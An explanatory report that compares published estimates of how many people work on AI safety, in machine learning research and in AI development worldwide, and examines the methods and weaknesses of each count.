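C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into the safety of current systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also makes current systems safer. SL is the fraction of work on the safety of current systems that also helps with advanced AI. Leech then assumed that this work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at advanced AI.

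As an invented example, suppose that C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 academics. After the 80% discount, their work would be worth as much as that of 117 dedicated researchers. For comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time, and about 110 researchers in a review of the field's publications in 2019. So academics could contribute as much as the dedicated field even if fewer than 1% of them did relevant work.

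The formula can be rewritten as SL × (C × CS + S), so halving SL halves the result. If nothing learned from current systems carries over, SL is zero and so is the result. Christiano and his critics disagreed about much the same thing six years later.

The most detailed objection came from a commenter called Buck, who gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Buck thought aligning advanced AI probably takes focused attention, and that people trying to do something else rarely solve its central problems. He thought the dedicated field did about 70% of the valuable work, which implies a much larger discount than 80%. He also pointed out that Leech had found nine relevant academic results from two decades, but two more important ones from the dedicated field in the previous year alone. Leech answered that the nine were just examples he happened to come across.

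Another commenter, who was helping to introduce AI in hospital radiology clinics, thought that Leech had missed a lot of safety work in industry, where companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models reliable. But he believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how the models work. If he's right, even research on a topic that seems relevant should count for much less in an estimate of safety work.

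Another objection is that the same argument applies to almost any cause. Many academics study animals, but few people would conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Leech accepted that counting indirect work might not change the ranking of causes, but thought the absolute amount of work still mattered to people planning for the field. He later wrote that the numbers in his post were wrong but the argument was sound.

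Leech's result can't simply be added to McAleese's 1,100. The 117 in the example is a measure of how useful the academics' work is, and 585 people do that work. Leech's estimate also excluded university safety groups that were already well known, to avoid counting them twice.

Which groups count as part of the field has changed since then. Leech gave the Stanford Center for AI Safety as an example of relevant work outside the field, because it studied many of the same topics without mentioning alignment or human-level AI. In 2025, McAleese included the centre in his list of technical organisations with 20 FTEs, as many as MATS. Reclassifying an existing group in this way can raise the count of AI safety researchers even if nobody new is hired.

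### Are there a few thousand?

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours in February 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi puts the number of people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI at "a few thousand". The article says McAleese's 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. McAleese's list does include some that don't, such as the European AI Office and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but he missed many people outside safety organisations.

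80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats the estimate, and adds that some of these people work on risks other than AI systems seeking power for themselves, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, or small groups using it to seize power. The estimate therefore has a wider scope than Hilton's January 2023 estimate of 400 FTEs, which covered only direct work on existential risk. It also counts people instead of FTEs. Comparing the two directly would greatly exaggerate growth.

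Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave a similar answer when a reader of his newsletter asked for a breakdown by type of risk. Based on his knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, but they hadn't been published.

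Correcting the known mistakes in McAleese's lists would add only about 50 people, far too few to bring the total to a few thousand. Using AISI's own figure would add 50 and restoring the "Other" row of 2022 would add 80, while correcting the figures for the two broad institutes would remove 30 and leaving out the three support organisations would remove 48. Reaching 3,000 would require nearly 2,000 more people in universities, companies, governments and new organisations. That is possible, but nobody has published a list of them. On the other hand, 80,000 Hours argues that the field is badly neglected, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate its size.

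Figures from training programmes give the estimate some support. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. If the field had only 1,100 jobs, BlueDot's former students would hold about nine in ten of them, which is hard to believe because many senior researchers started work before BlueDot existed. If its former students held a third, the field would have about 3,000 people.

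However, BlueDot may use a broader definition of an AI safety job than McAleese does. BlueDot might count a civil servant who works on AI policy, for example, even if McAleese's list doesn't include them. Some students may also have had such a job before they enrolled. The comparison suggests that 1,100 is too low for a broad definition, but it doesn't show how many people do research on catastrophic risk.

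Fellowships are growing quickly too. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that bring people into the field, expect about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows to train in AI safety during 2026. That is more than three times the number of technical researchers in McAleese's count, but he counted people working in the field at one time, while the fellowship figure covers everyone who trains over a year. If each research fellowship lasted three months, the 2,000 fellows would amount to 500 FTEs over the year. Some people take more than one fellowship, and others leave the field afterwards. Those who want to stay may not find jobs, since many applicants for AI safety jobs lack what employers are looking for.

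Surveys are less useful for estimating the size of the field. 80,000 Hours mentions one in which Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, asked several hundred people what had led them to AI safety. The number of replies gives only a minimum for the field's size, and McAleese's count is higher than that.

80,000 Hours has compared counts with different scopes. Its guide to fieldbuilding describes growth of 3,000%, from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and cites Todd for the earlier figure. Todd's estimate of about 30 covered only technical researchers, but the 2025 figure includes some 500 people in non-technical work. The number of technical researchers grew from about 30 to about 600, or 1,900%.

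The table below lists the estimates from the narrowest definition to the broadest. Leech's figure is the number of academics he started with, and he thought only a small share of their work was relevant.

| Who counts | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working directly on aligning superintelligent AI | June 2026 | A handful of groups and scattered individuals; no headcount | Nguyen and Barnett |
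| People doing direct alignment research, including on current models | June 2026 | A few hundred | Christiano's reply to Nguyen and Barnett |
| Technical researchers at listed organisations | September 2025 | 604 or 620 FTEs | McAleese |
| Technical and non-technical workers at listed organisations | September 2025 | About 1,100 FTEs | McAleese |
| People working on misalignment | Undated | Thousands, not tens of thousands | Todd |
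| People focused on any of the major risks from advanced AI | February 2026 | A few thousand | 80,000 Hours |
| All academic computer scientists working on AI | 2020 | 84,000 to 103,000 | Leech |

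## How many machine learning researchers and AI PhDs are there?

Published counts of machine learning researchers range from about 5,000 to 90,000 worldwide. Even the highest is below Todd's 2022 estimate of 100,000 capabilities researchers. Most of the counts date from 2017 to 2020, and the people who made them kept changing their methods, so the counts are better evidence of the field's size than of its growth.

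### Element AI's searches of LinkedIn

Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI software, estimated in 2017 that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could build machine learning systems. News stories and recruiters repeated the figure, though it wasn't clear at first how the company had arrived at it. *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, a Bloomberg article in IndustryWeek, reports that Element AI had looked only for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, which leaves out anyone who builds machine learning systems without going to such conferences.

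In February 2018, the company published a new estimate of about 22,000. It had searched LinkedIn for people with a PhD whose profiles mentioned a technical term, such as deep learning or computer vision, and a programming tool, such as Python or TensorFlow. A month later, a think tank inside the European Commission still used the old figure of 10,000, as Roca notes in *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members* (2019).

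Element AI's search also restricted when people had earned their PhDs, and without that restriction it found up to 90,000 people. The restriction therefore explains the whole fourfold difference, but news reports differ on what it was. According to IndustryWeek, people had to have earned their PhD since 2015. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI* says they needed to have it by 2015, so that they would have some work experience.

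The numbers fit IndustryWeek's version better. If BetaKit were right, dropping the rule would add only people who graduated after 2015, so about 68,000 people would have earned their PhDs in little more than two years, three times as many as in all the years before. In IndustryWeek's version, the 68,000 graduated before 2015, which is much easier to believe. But it also means that the 22,000 include only recent graduates and leave out, for example, someone who finished a PhD in 2014 and was running a deep learning laboratory.

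Element AI also ran a stricter search for people who listed specialised machine learning software, and found 6,138. About 5,400 of them published research and presented it at conferences.

Element AI's LinkedIn count rose by 66% in 2019, from 22,064 to 36,524. Element AI (2019) describes the people it counted as self-identified specialists and doesn't mention a PhD. If the search still covered only PhDs earned since 2015, it included four years of graduates instead of three, which alone would raise the count by a third even if universities awarded the same number of PhDs every year.

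Some people may also have added AI to their profiles without changing what they did. Roca, who worked with LinkedIn's data at Microsoft, warns that users list fashionable skills they have never used at work, and that a keyword search also finds recruiters and salespeople. He trained a program on job advertisements to tell AI specialists from these others. It correctly classified 99.7% of the advertisements it hadn't seen, but he had used keywords to label them, so this doesn't show how well the program works on real profiles. He chose not to publish a worldwide count.

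LinkedIn also has few users in some countries, including China, so Element AI probably missed many researchers there. The company had a commercial reason to make experts look scarce, since firms that can't hire their own are more likely to buy AI services. Jean-François Gagné, its chief executive, said he wanted governments and universities to train more people.

For the last edition of its report, in 2020, Element AI used a broader search and found 477,956 people in the AI industry, only 1% of them in research, according to BetaKit. That is about 4,800 researchers, or between 2,400 and 7,200 given the rounding. The number is much lower than the 36,524 reported in 2019 because Element AI had started to separate researchers from engineers and people who turn AI into products.

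### Counting the authors of papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at peer-reviewed conferences, so counting the people named on conference papers gives an estimate of how many researchers there are. Element AI found 22,400 people who had written at least one paper for 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019) reports that this was 36% more than in 2015 and 19% more than in 2017. Those percentages imply about 16,500 authors in 2015 and 18,800 in 2017, with average growth of 11% a year between 2015 and 2018.

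The previous edition covered only three conferences, so comparing its 5,400 publishing experts with the 22,400 would make the field appear to have quadrupled. Element AI presumably recounted the earlier years using all 21 conferences, because otherwise its growth rates would be much higher.

The series ends in 2018. For the 2020 edition, Element AI (2020) counted people who had posted papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. The company explained that conferences have limited places and therefore don't capture the field's full growth. The objection is reasonable, but authors on arXiv are a different group, so their number can't extend the earlier series.

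Author counts include many people who don't do machine learning research for a living. Students write many of the papers, and some will leave research when they graduate. A doctor who supplies medical images for one paper counts as much as the researcher who designed the model. Only about 4,000 of the 22,400 authors had done research with a notable impact on the field, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*.

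The counts also miss researchers at companies that keep their results secret. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) points out that industry staff have less reason to publish than academics do. Element AI acknowledged that it might have left out private laboratories, think tanks and independent researchers, according to TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. Secrecy also affects estimates of growth, because if a company stops publishing its best work, its researchers disappear from the count even though they are still doing the same jobs.

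Publishing habits can change the count too. Suppose 1,000 researchers each publish every other year, with half of them publishing in any given year. A yearly count of authors would be 500. If they all started publishing every year, the count would double, even though the number of researchers stayed the same.

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, examines where leading AI researchers come from and where they work. It compares authors at the 2019 and 2022 meetings of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The share with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%. MacroPolo treats these authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers because NeurIPS accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. But the acceptance rate applies to papers, so an author with one accepted paper and four rejected ones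 is also in the sample.

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes random samples of 175 papers with 675 authors in 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors in 2022. MacroPolo looked up each author's education and employer, and recorded whether the author was still a graduate student.

The samples allow a rough estimate of the total. The average paper had 3.9 authors in 2019 and 4.7 in 2022. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. (MacroPolo also gives the 2022 number as 2,761, but only 2,671 matches the acceptance rate.) Multiplying papers by authors gives about 5,500 names in 2019 and 12,400 in 2022. These are upper limits on the number of different people, since anyone with two papers appears twice. The number of names grew faster than the number of papers (31% a year compared with 23%) because author lists got longer, which may only mean that researchers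 worked in bigger teams.

### Attendance at ICML and NeurIPS

Attendance is easier to find than the number of different authors, because conferences publish it. The table below shows attendance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), from the fact sheets of ICML (2024), ICML (2025) and ICML (2026).

| Year | Total attendance | In person |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,429 | All |
| 2018 | 5,019 | All |
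| 2019 | 6,483 | All |
| 2020 | 10,806 | None |
| 2021 | 8,863 | None |
| 2022 | 7,103 | 4,893 |
| 2023 | 7,921 | 6,872 |
| 2024 | 9,095 | Not given |
| 2025 | More than 8,000 | More than 95% |
| 2026 | 22,789 | 20,456 |

The claim that 30,000 people attended ICML is wrong on these figures. The 2026 total comes from the opening day and may change a little, but it would have to rise by nearly a third to reach 30,000. No earlier meeting was half as large.

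Online attendance distorts the series. When ICML moved online in 2020, people no longer had to pay for flights and hotels, and attendance rose by 67%. It then fell in each of the next two years, although machine learning was presumably not shrinking. In-person attendance was only 6% higher in 2023 than in 2019.

The growth rate also depends heavily on the years chosen. Attendance grew by about 16% a year from 2017 to 2025, but by only about 4% a year from 2019 to 2025. Extending the first period to 2026 raises its rate to 28%, because attendance nearly tripled between the 2025 meeting in Vancouver and the 2026 meeting in Seoul. The number of machine learning researchers can't have grown that much in a year. Venue size also limits attendance, and the Seoul meeting sold out. ICML (2026) told authors that they could publish without attending in person, and many of the people who do attend are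 recruiters, sponsors or students with no paper.

NeurIPS was expected to draw 13,500 people in 2019, up 41% from 2018 and more than 800% from 2012, according to ICT.Moscow's *AI Index 2019*, a summary of a yearly Stanford University report. That implies about 9,600 people in 2018 and fewer than 1,500 in 2012. The 2019 figure is a forecast, and the next year's conferences moved online.

Submissions to ICML rose from 1,037 in 2015 to 12,107 in 2025, or 28% a year, according to Wikipedia's *International Conference on Machine Learning*. Accepted papers rose at the same rate, from 270 to 3,260. Submissions doubled to 24,371 in 2026. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so adding up submissions across conferences can count the same paper more than once, and a researcher who used to submit one paper a year may now submit three. The number of researchers has therefore probably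 grown more slowly than the number of papers. Between 2015 and 2018, the number of authors Element AI counted grew by only 11% a year.

The number of ICML reviewers is another imperfect measure, because conferences need more reviewers when they get more papers and can recruit less experienced people. It rose 46%, from 7,474 in 2024 to 10,943 in 2025.

The best consistent series would count each author at NeurIPS and ICML once per year. Both conferences publish their papers with authors' names, so this could be done for every year since 2015. The hard part is telling apart people who share a name and recognising one person who signs papers in two ways. The series would still depend on how often people publish, but unlike attendance figures, it would not be affected by online tickets or venue size.

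### PhDs awarded each year

In its annual Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association asks North American computing departments how many PhDs they have awarded and in which specialities. The survey is the source of the PhD trends in Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report Chapter 4* (2022). In 2018, 21% of new computer science PhDs had specialised in AI or machine learning, according to SPE's *AI Index 2019 Assesses Global AI Research, Investment, and Impact*.

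The US government counts degrees by the name of the field. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) found that American universities awarded 205 PhDs in "Artificial intelligence" in 2022. They also awarded 1,484 in "Computer science", and many of those graduates had studied machine learning. If the share was 21%, as in 2018, that would add about 310 people to the 205.

The Council classified 154 of 2,320 fields of study as relevant to AI, including parts of engineering and mathematics. PhDs in these fields rose by 48% between 2010 and 2022. PhDs in the fields most relevant to software grew by 2.9% a year between 2015 and 2022, or roughly a fifth in total. Bachelor's degrees in the same fields grew by 8.2% a year.

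The Council's figures probably understate the growth in machine learning PhDs. If half the students in a computer science department switch from databases to machine learning, the department awards the same number of computer science PhDs as before. The Taulbee Survey can show this change because it collects data on specialities.

Growth in PhDs also depends on how many students universities can teach. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that applications to one Berkeley PhD programme in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, while the yearly intake rose from 10 to 38. Across the United States, the number of computer science PhD students hardly changed between 2007 and 2017.

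Dividing the number of safety researchers worldwide by one year's PhD graduates in the US gives absurd results. McAleese's 2025 count of about 600 technical safety researchers is nearly 300% of the 205 AI PhDs, and 36% of the AI and computer science PhDs combined.

A yearly number of graduates can give a rough estimate of the workforce if one knows how long they stay:

researchers = graduates per year × average years in research

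If all 1,689 graduates in AI and computer science each year went into machine learning research and stayed for five years, there would be about 8,400 of them at any time, or about 33,800 if they stayed for 20 years. These estimates assume that the number of graduates and the length of time they stay have both been steady for a long time. Many graduates work on something else, and 59% of the AI-related PhDs in 2022 went to people who weren't US citizens, some of whom will leave the country. Other people become researchers without a PhD, and the Council notes that OpenAI has hired some straight out of high school.

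A more useful figure would be the share of each year's machine learning PhDs who take a job in AI safety.

### The study of IT consultancies

In the most detailed recent search, Schons and colleagues looked for people at IT consultancies who could help with AI safety research, most of whom conference lists would miss. They screened 2,121 organisations in the summer of 2025 and kept 403. The estimate of 1,121 people given earlier is for those 403 organisations.

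Schons and colleagues looked for people who could train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, work out why training had gone wrong, and understand research papers. People did not need to have published anything to qualify. Many good engineers would meet these criteria, so the definition is broader than that of a machine learning researcher.

Two people first read 585 LinkedIn profiles and decided that 153 qualified. The team used most of these profiles to build three keyword filters from words that distinguished the people who qualified from those who didn't. "Research scientist" and "interpretability" counted in a person's favour, while "customer" and "certificate" counted against. The team also asked three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whether each person could design complex machine learning systems from scratch, and told them to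 reject data scientists and people who only adapted existing models.

The team used language models to read about 250,000 profiles. For the largest firms, it had only the number of people who matched each keyword filter, so it simulated individual profiles from those totals. It then halved the resulting estimates because simulated profiles had given higher numbers than real ones.

A statistical model then combined the six verdicts on each person. It allowed for shared mistakes, since three language models can easily misread the same profile in the same way. It started from the assumption that experts make up 10% of staff at firms with fewer than 100 people, with the share falling in steps to 0.1% at firms with more than 10,000.

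This assumption has a large effect. On the profiles that people had checked, the model found 79% of the experts and wrongly labeled about 7% of the non-experts as experts. With those error rates, a person the model labels an expert has about a 54% chance of being one at a small firm where 10% of staff are experts, but only about a 1% chance at a firm where 0.1% are.

Tata Consultancy Services has the highest estimate, with 87 experts among 640,000 employees. The estimate was zero for 126 of the 403 firms. Eight organisations also did a three-day trial to build a method for making a model forget information. Three scored above 90%, so at least some consultancies have people who can do demanding technical work.

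The method works badly at AI companies. It gave an estimate of nine experts at Anthropic, which Schons and colleagues say is partly because no language model had read its staff's profiles. But the language models did read profiles from Google DeepMind, and each accepted between 1,285 and 1,803 people out of 6,500, yet the final estimate was 237. At OpenAI, they accepted between 397 and 845, and the final estimate was 96. The method assumes that only 1% of staff at firms of this size are experts, which probably lowered both estimates. That assumption may suit consultancies, but a worldwide count by the same method would miss most of the researchers at the companies that employ the most of them.

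### Which counts cover 2015 to 2025?

The table shows how far an analyst could follow each count. Approximate numbers for authors are calculations from the published figures.

| Count | Years and results | Can it be followed from 2015 to 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Element AI's LinkedIn searches | 22,064 in 2018; 36,524 in 2019 | No; the 2020 search used different categories |
| Element AI's authors at 21 conferences | About 16,500 in 2015; 22,400 in 2018 | Only to 2018 |
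| Author names at NeurIPS, from MacroPolo's samples | About 5,500 in 2019; 12,400 in 2022 | No; two years only, with some people counted twice |
| Different authors at NeurIPS and ICML | An analyst would have to count them from the published papers | Yes, with one method for every year |
| NeurIPS attendance | About 9,600 in 2018; 13,500 expected in 2019 | No |
| ICML attendance | 2,429 in 2017; more than 8,000 in 2025 | From 2017, with a break when it moved online |
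| Papers submitted to ICML | 1,037 in 2015; 12,107 in 2025 | Yes, but it counts papers |
| AI PhDs in the Taulbee Survey | Yearly | Yes, but only new graduates in North America |
| US PhDs in fields relevant to AI software | Growth of 2.9% a year, 2015 to 2022 | Only to 2022 in the Council's report, and only new graduates |
| Experts at IT consultancies | 1,121 in 2025 | No; one year only |

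## How many people build AI systems across the whole economy?

Much of the work of building AI systems is preparing data, adapting existing models, writing the software around them and keeping the systems running, rather than research. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita counted 519,000 AI developers in the United States alone, nearly six times the highest worldwide count of machine learning researchers. A count based on a looser definition gives about 1.6 million people worldwide, but it leaves out nearly everyone in China.

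Early estimates were just as far apart. In December 2017, the Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that the world had 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners. In 2018, Diffbot, a company that collects data from web pages, counted 720,325 people with machine learning skills. It's much more likely that the companies counted different groups of people than that the workforce at least doubled in about a year, since many people claim a skill without having a job that uses it.

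### Which jobs CSET counts

Under CSET's older definition of an AI worker, researchers picked occupations from the government's official list and counted everyone in them. If software developers are among those occupations, for example, the count includes a developer who maintains a payroll system. This method produced a count of nearly 28 million, or roughly one American worker in six.

CSET still sees some uses for the older method. Official occupation categories change slowly, so analysts can track them over many years and link them to government data on pay and education. But the method measures how many people might be able to do AI work, and it misses AI developers whose occupations aren't on the list.

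For the new definition, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita ask two questions about each job. The table shows which combinations of answers they include.

| Does the job contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems? | Needs technical AI skills | May need them | Doesn't need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| Maybe | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| No | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

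The top row is looser than CSET's written definition, which requires both a direct contribution and specialised skills. A project manager on a team that builds AI models counts, but a cloud database administrator doesn't. "AI systems" also includes applications built on top of a model, so a programmer can count without having trained a model.

### How the classifier works

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita applied this definition to job postings collected by Lightcast, a company that sells labour-market data. Experts first read 1,023 postings and decided that 230 were for AI development jobs.

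Nobody could read hundreds of millions of postings this way, so the team wrote more than 60 rules to label them automatically. Some rules searched for keywords. The phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted as evidence for an AI development job, and the job title "attorney" counted as evidence against. Other rules asked a language model a question, such as whether a business analyst would mainly help develop an AI product or mainly build dashboards. The rules often gave conflicting results, so the team combined them into one label per posting, using a statistical model fitted to the pattern of agreement among the rules.

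The team labelled 50,000 postings this way and used them to train a classifier, a program that labels each posting yes or no. They then ran it on all 484.6 million US postings in Lightcast's data from January 2010 to February 2026, and it picked out about 1.6 million.

To test the classifier, they labelled another 108 postings by hand. It found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted 7 of the 63 others, so it was right about 92% of the time. (The published table of results swaps the 45 and the 63, but the error rates only make sense this way round.)

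The test doesn't show how many of the 1.6 million postings are mistakes, because AI development jobs made up 42% of the test postings but are fewer than 1% of all postings. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in nine postings for other jobs, as it did in the test, it would have picked out more than 50 million. It must therefore make far fewer mistakes on ordinary postings for nurses or drivers than on the test postings, many of which probably mentioned AI. But nearly all postings are for other jobs, so if the classifier wrongly accepted just one in a thousand of them, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million would be mistakes.

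### From postings to workers

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita had no direct count of people in AI development jobs, so they estimated it from the postings. For each occupation, they calculated

AI developers = AI development share of the occupation's postings × people employed in the occupation

and then added up the results. For example, 52% of postings for data scientists were for AI development. If a country had 100,000 data scientists, the method would count 52,000 of them. The share was 94% for machine learning engineers, 74% for engineers who work on language processing, and 66% for general AI engineers. Some postings for machine learning engineers failed to qualify because the work was mostly ordinary software development.

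An estimated 519,000 people across all occupations were building AI systems in March 2026, about 0.3% of American workers. Data scientists and data engineers are the largest groups. Managers, such as vice presidents of engineering, make up a much larger share of the estimated workforce than of the job postings.

The method assumes that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's existing jobs as of its job postings. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI jobs, but they cite studies of other skills that support it.

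There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Job postings show whom employers want to hire now, while the workforce includes people hired ten years ago to do something else. If AI work is spreading within an occupation, it will make up a larger share of postings than of jobs, and the estimate will be too high. The estimate will also be too high if AI developers change employers more often than others in the occupation, because each move can produce a new posting.

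The estimate could also be too low. AI development jobs were 0.3% of all postings since 2010 but 0.8% of postings in 2025. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita don't say which years they used to calculate each occupation's share. If they used all of them, the early years, when AI jobs were rarer, would pull the estimate down.

### American job postings since 2010

CSET's job postings are the best long series for demand because they cover every year from 2010 to 2025 with one definition and one classifier. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita chart each year's share, but the only yearly number they print is 331,445 postings for 2025. That is about a fifth of all AI development postings since 2010, and about four times the average of roughly 84,000 a year from 2010 to 2024.

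Part of the increase comes from growth in Lightcast's data as a whole. AI development jobs made up nearly three times as large a share of all postings in 2025 as in the earlier years combined.

Both the number and the share fell in 2023, interrupting their rise. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita think this may reflect a wider, temporary fall in demand for technical staff. The share has grown again since 2024, perhaps because employers began looking for people who could work with large language models.

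The series could also exaggerate long-run growth in demand if the classifier misses more of the older postings. The classifier learned from labels based on today's idea of AI work, and employers in 2010 might have described similar work as data mining or pattern recognition.

### interface's 1.6 million AI professionals

The most detailed worldwide count comes from interface, a technology policy think tank in Berlin. The count uses data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public career profiles.

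*AI's Missing Link* (Pal, Lazzaroni and Mendoza, 2024) searched 659 million profiles for anyone who had ever held a job title such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", or who had at least one of 11 skills, including deep learning and TensorFlow. The search found 1,587,621 people.

This definition is broad. Of the people Pal and colleagues found, 63% qualified through their skills alone, and in about half of the skill matches, Revelio's software had inferred the skill from the rest of the profile. Someone who took a course in machine learning and never used it could qualify, as could someone who left an AI job years ago. When Pal and colleagues looked up 100 people at random, they couldn't confirm that 16 belonged in the count, although some of the 16 may have deleted or changed their profiles.

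The search also misses people who work on AI but have a general job title, such as "principal engineer", and list none of the 11 skills on their profiles.

Because the pool was mixed, interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) divided it into three tiers. The table gives German numbers for September 2025 from interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026). It also gives average shares for 19 European countries in April 2024 from interface and CEPS's *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (2025).

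| Tier | Who belongs in it | People in Germany | Average share in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People who know about AI but have a non-technical job or work in another field | Nearly 25,000 | 22% |
| 1 | Software and data professionals who may use basic machine learning | More than 75,000 | 63% |
| 2 | Researchers and engineers who develop, apply or study deep learning | More than 17,000 | 15% |

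Only tier 2 is limited to people who work with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models and image generators. A business analyst who uses AI tools to write reports would be in tier 0, but interface counts all three tiers in its 1.6 million "technical AI professionals". If the European shares held worldwide, about 350,000 of the 1.6 million would not have a technical AI job.

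To assign the tiers, interface took a random sample of 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, explain its reasoning about each profile before choosing a tier. The model's choice matched that of human reviewers on 80 of 100 test profiles. interface argues that this is accurate enough for national totals because errors matter less in large groups. This holds only if the errors in each direction roughly cancel, which is unlikely for a small tier next to a large one.

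Suppose 15% of people belong in tier 2. If the model misses a fifth of them and wrongly puts a tenth of everyone else in tier 2, the estimated share will be 20.5%. In a pool of 1.6 million, that would overstate the number of people in tier 2 by 88,000.

### How many are AI researchers and engineers?

Neither of interface's papers on the tiers gives a worldwide total for tier 2 in its text, but applying the European average of 15% to 1.6 million people gives a rough estimate of 240,000. The share is similar in San Francisco, where interface finds 23.86 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants, 3.34 of them in tier 2.

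The true share is probably lower. interface found that tier 2 was a smaller part of the AI workforce in the United States and Britain than in the EU, and smallest of all in India, which has almost as many AI professionals as the United States. A share of 10% would give 160,000 people, so 160,000 to 240,000 is a reasonable guess for the countries interface covers. This range is well above the counts of machine learning researchers because tier 2 also includes engineers who apply deep learning to products.

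The shares for individual countries are less reliable. South Korea has the highest, with 27% of its AI professionals in tier 2, followed by Israel with 23% and Japan with 20%. But Revelio's profiles cover only about 8% of South Korea's labour force and 3% of Japan's, compared with 94% of America's. Koreans with a public profile on an international site may be unusually specialised, so 27% may be too high for the country as a whole.

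Another count ranks countries quite differently. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,500 in Germany, according to ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026). The German figure is nearly three times interface's tier 2 figure, and India's is less than a quarter of the American one. The index counts people who write papers or file patents, which differs from counting people with jobs in deep learning.

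### Why the same total twice doesn't mean no growth

*Technical Tiers* estimates the AI workforce at about 1.6 million people, using data collected in 2024. *Talent in, Talent out* reports about the same number using data from September 2025. The similar totals don't necessarily mean that the workforce had stopped growing.

But the two papers cover different populations. The first started with 659 million profiles and sampled 31 countries to assign the tiers. The second started with 616 million profiles, covered 84 countries with at least 1,000 AI professionals each, and assigned tiers in only 29 of them. With 43 million fewer profiles, interface could have found the same number of AI professionals even if the workforce had grown. AI professionals rose by about 8% as a share of all profiles, but that could mean interface lost more profiles from countries where AI jobs are rare.

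The figures for San Francisco show how much such changes can matter. Pal and colleagues counted 11 AI professionals per 1,000 workers there in 2024, while the 2026 paper gives 23.86 per 1,000 inhabitants. It's unlikely that the city's AI workforce more than doubled in under two years while the world total stayed the same. Perhaps interface drew the city's boundary differently, for example by including part of Silicon Valley. That would raise the figure, because San Jose had nearly 25 per 1,000 in the earlier paper.

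### The missing Chinese workforce

China is the largest gap in these counts. In 2024, Revelio had profiles for about 30 million people there, less than 4% of the labour force, because few Chinese workers use the sites it collects data from. *Talent in, Talent out* therefore leaves China out of its main analysis. Of the people trained in China, it counts only those who work abroad.

There is no good figure to fill the gap. interface mentions independent estimates that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai have more than 500,000 technology workers, but most technology workers don't build AI. interface also says that China has nearly half of the world's AI experts. If the same were true of all AI professionals, the world total would be about 3 million instead of 1.6 million. But interface doesn't define "experts" there, and a country's share of leading researchers may differ a lot from its share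 of ordinary developers. MacroPolo's similar figure of 47% for Chinese authors at NeurIPS is based on where people took their first degree, and many of them now work in other countries.

Leaving out China also distorts measured growth. Between 2024 and 2025, the Chinese-trained share of the AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in America and from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore. interface thinks more Chinese specialists are going home. An engineer who moves from California to Shanghai disappears from interface's total but may be doing the same job.

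### Are there other series that show growth?

The OECD's estimates are the closest thing to a time series of the AI workforce itself. *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* (Green and Lamby, 2023) counts workers with the skills to develop and maintain AI systems. Like CSET, it uses job postings to estimate how much of each occupation involves AI, then multiplies by employment in that occupation. The employment figures come from official labour force surveys, which governments repeat regularly, so the method can produce estimates for many years.

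In 2019, the AI workforce was 0.37% of all workers in the United States and 0.34% on average across the OECD, according to ITIF's *US Ranks 10th Among OECD Countries* (2023). CSET's US figure for 2026 is lower, at 0.3%, much more likely because CSET uses a stricter definition than because AI developers became rarer, since demand for them grew strongly over those seven years. The OECD's skills-based estimate is much closer to CSET's new estimate than to its old one.

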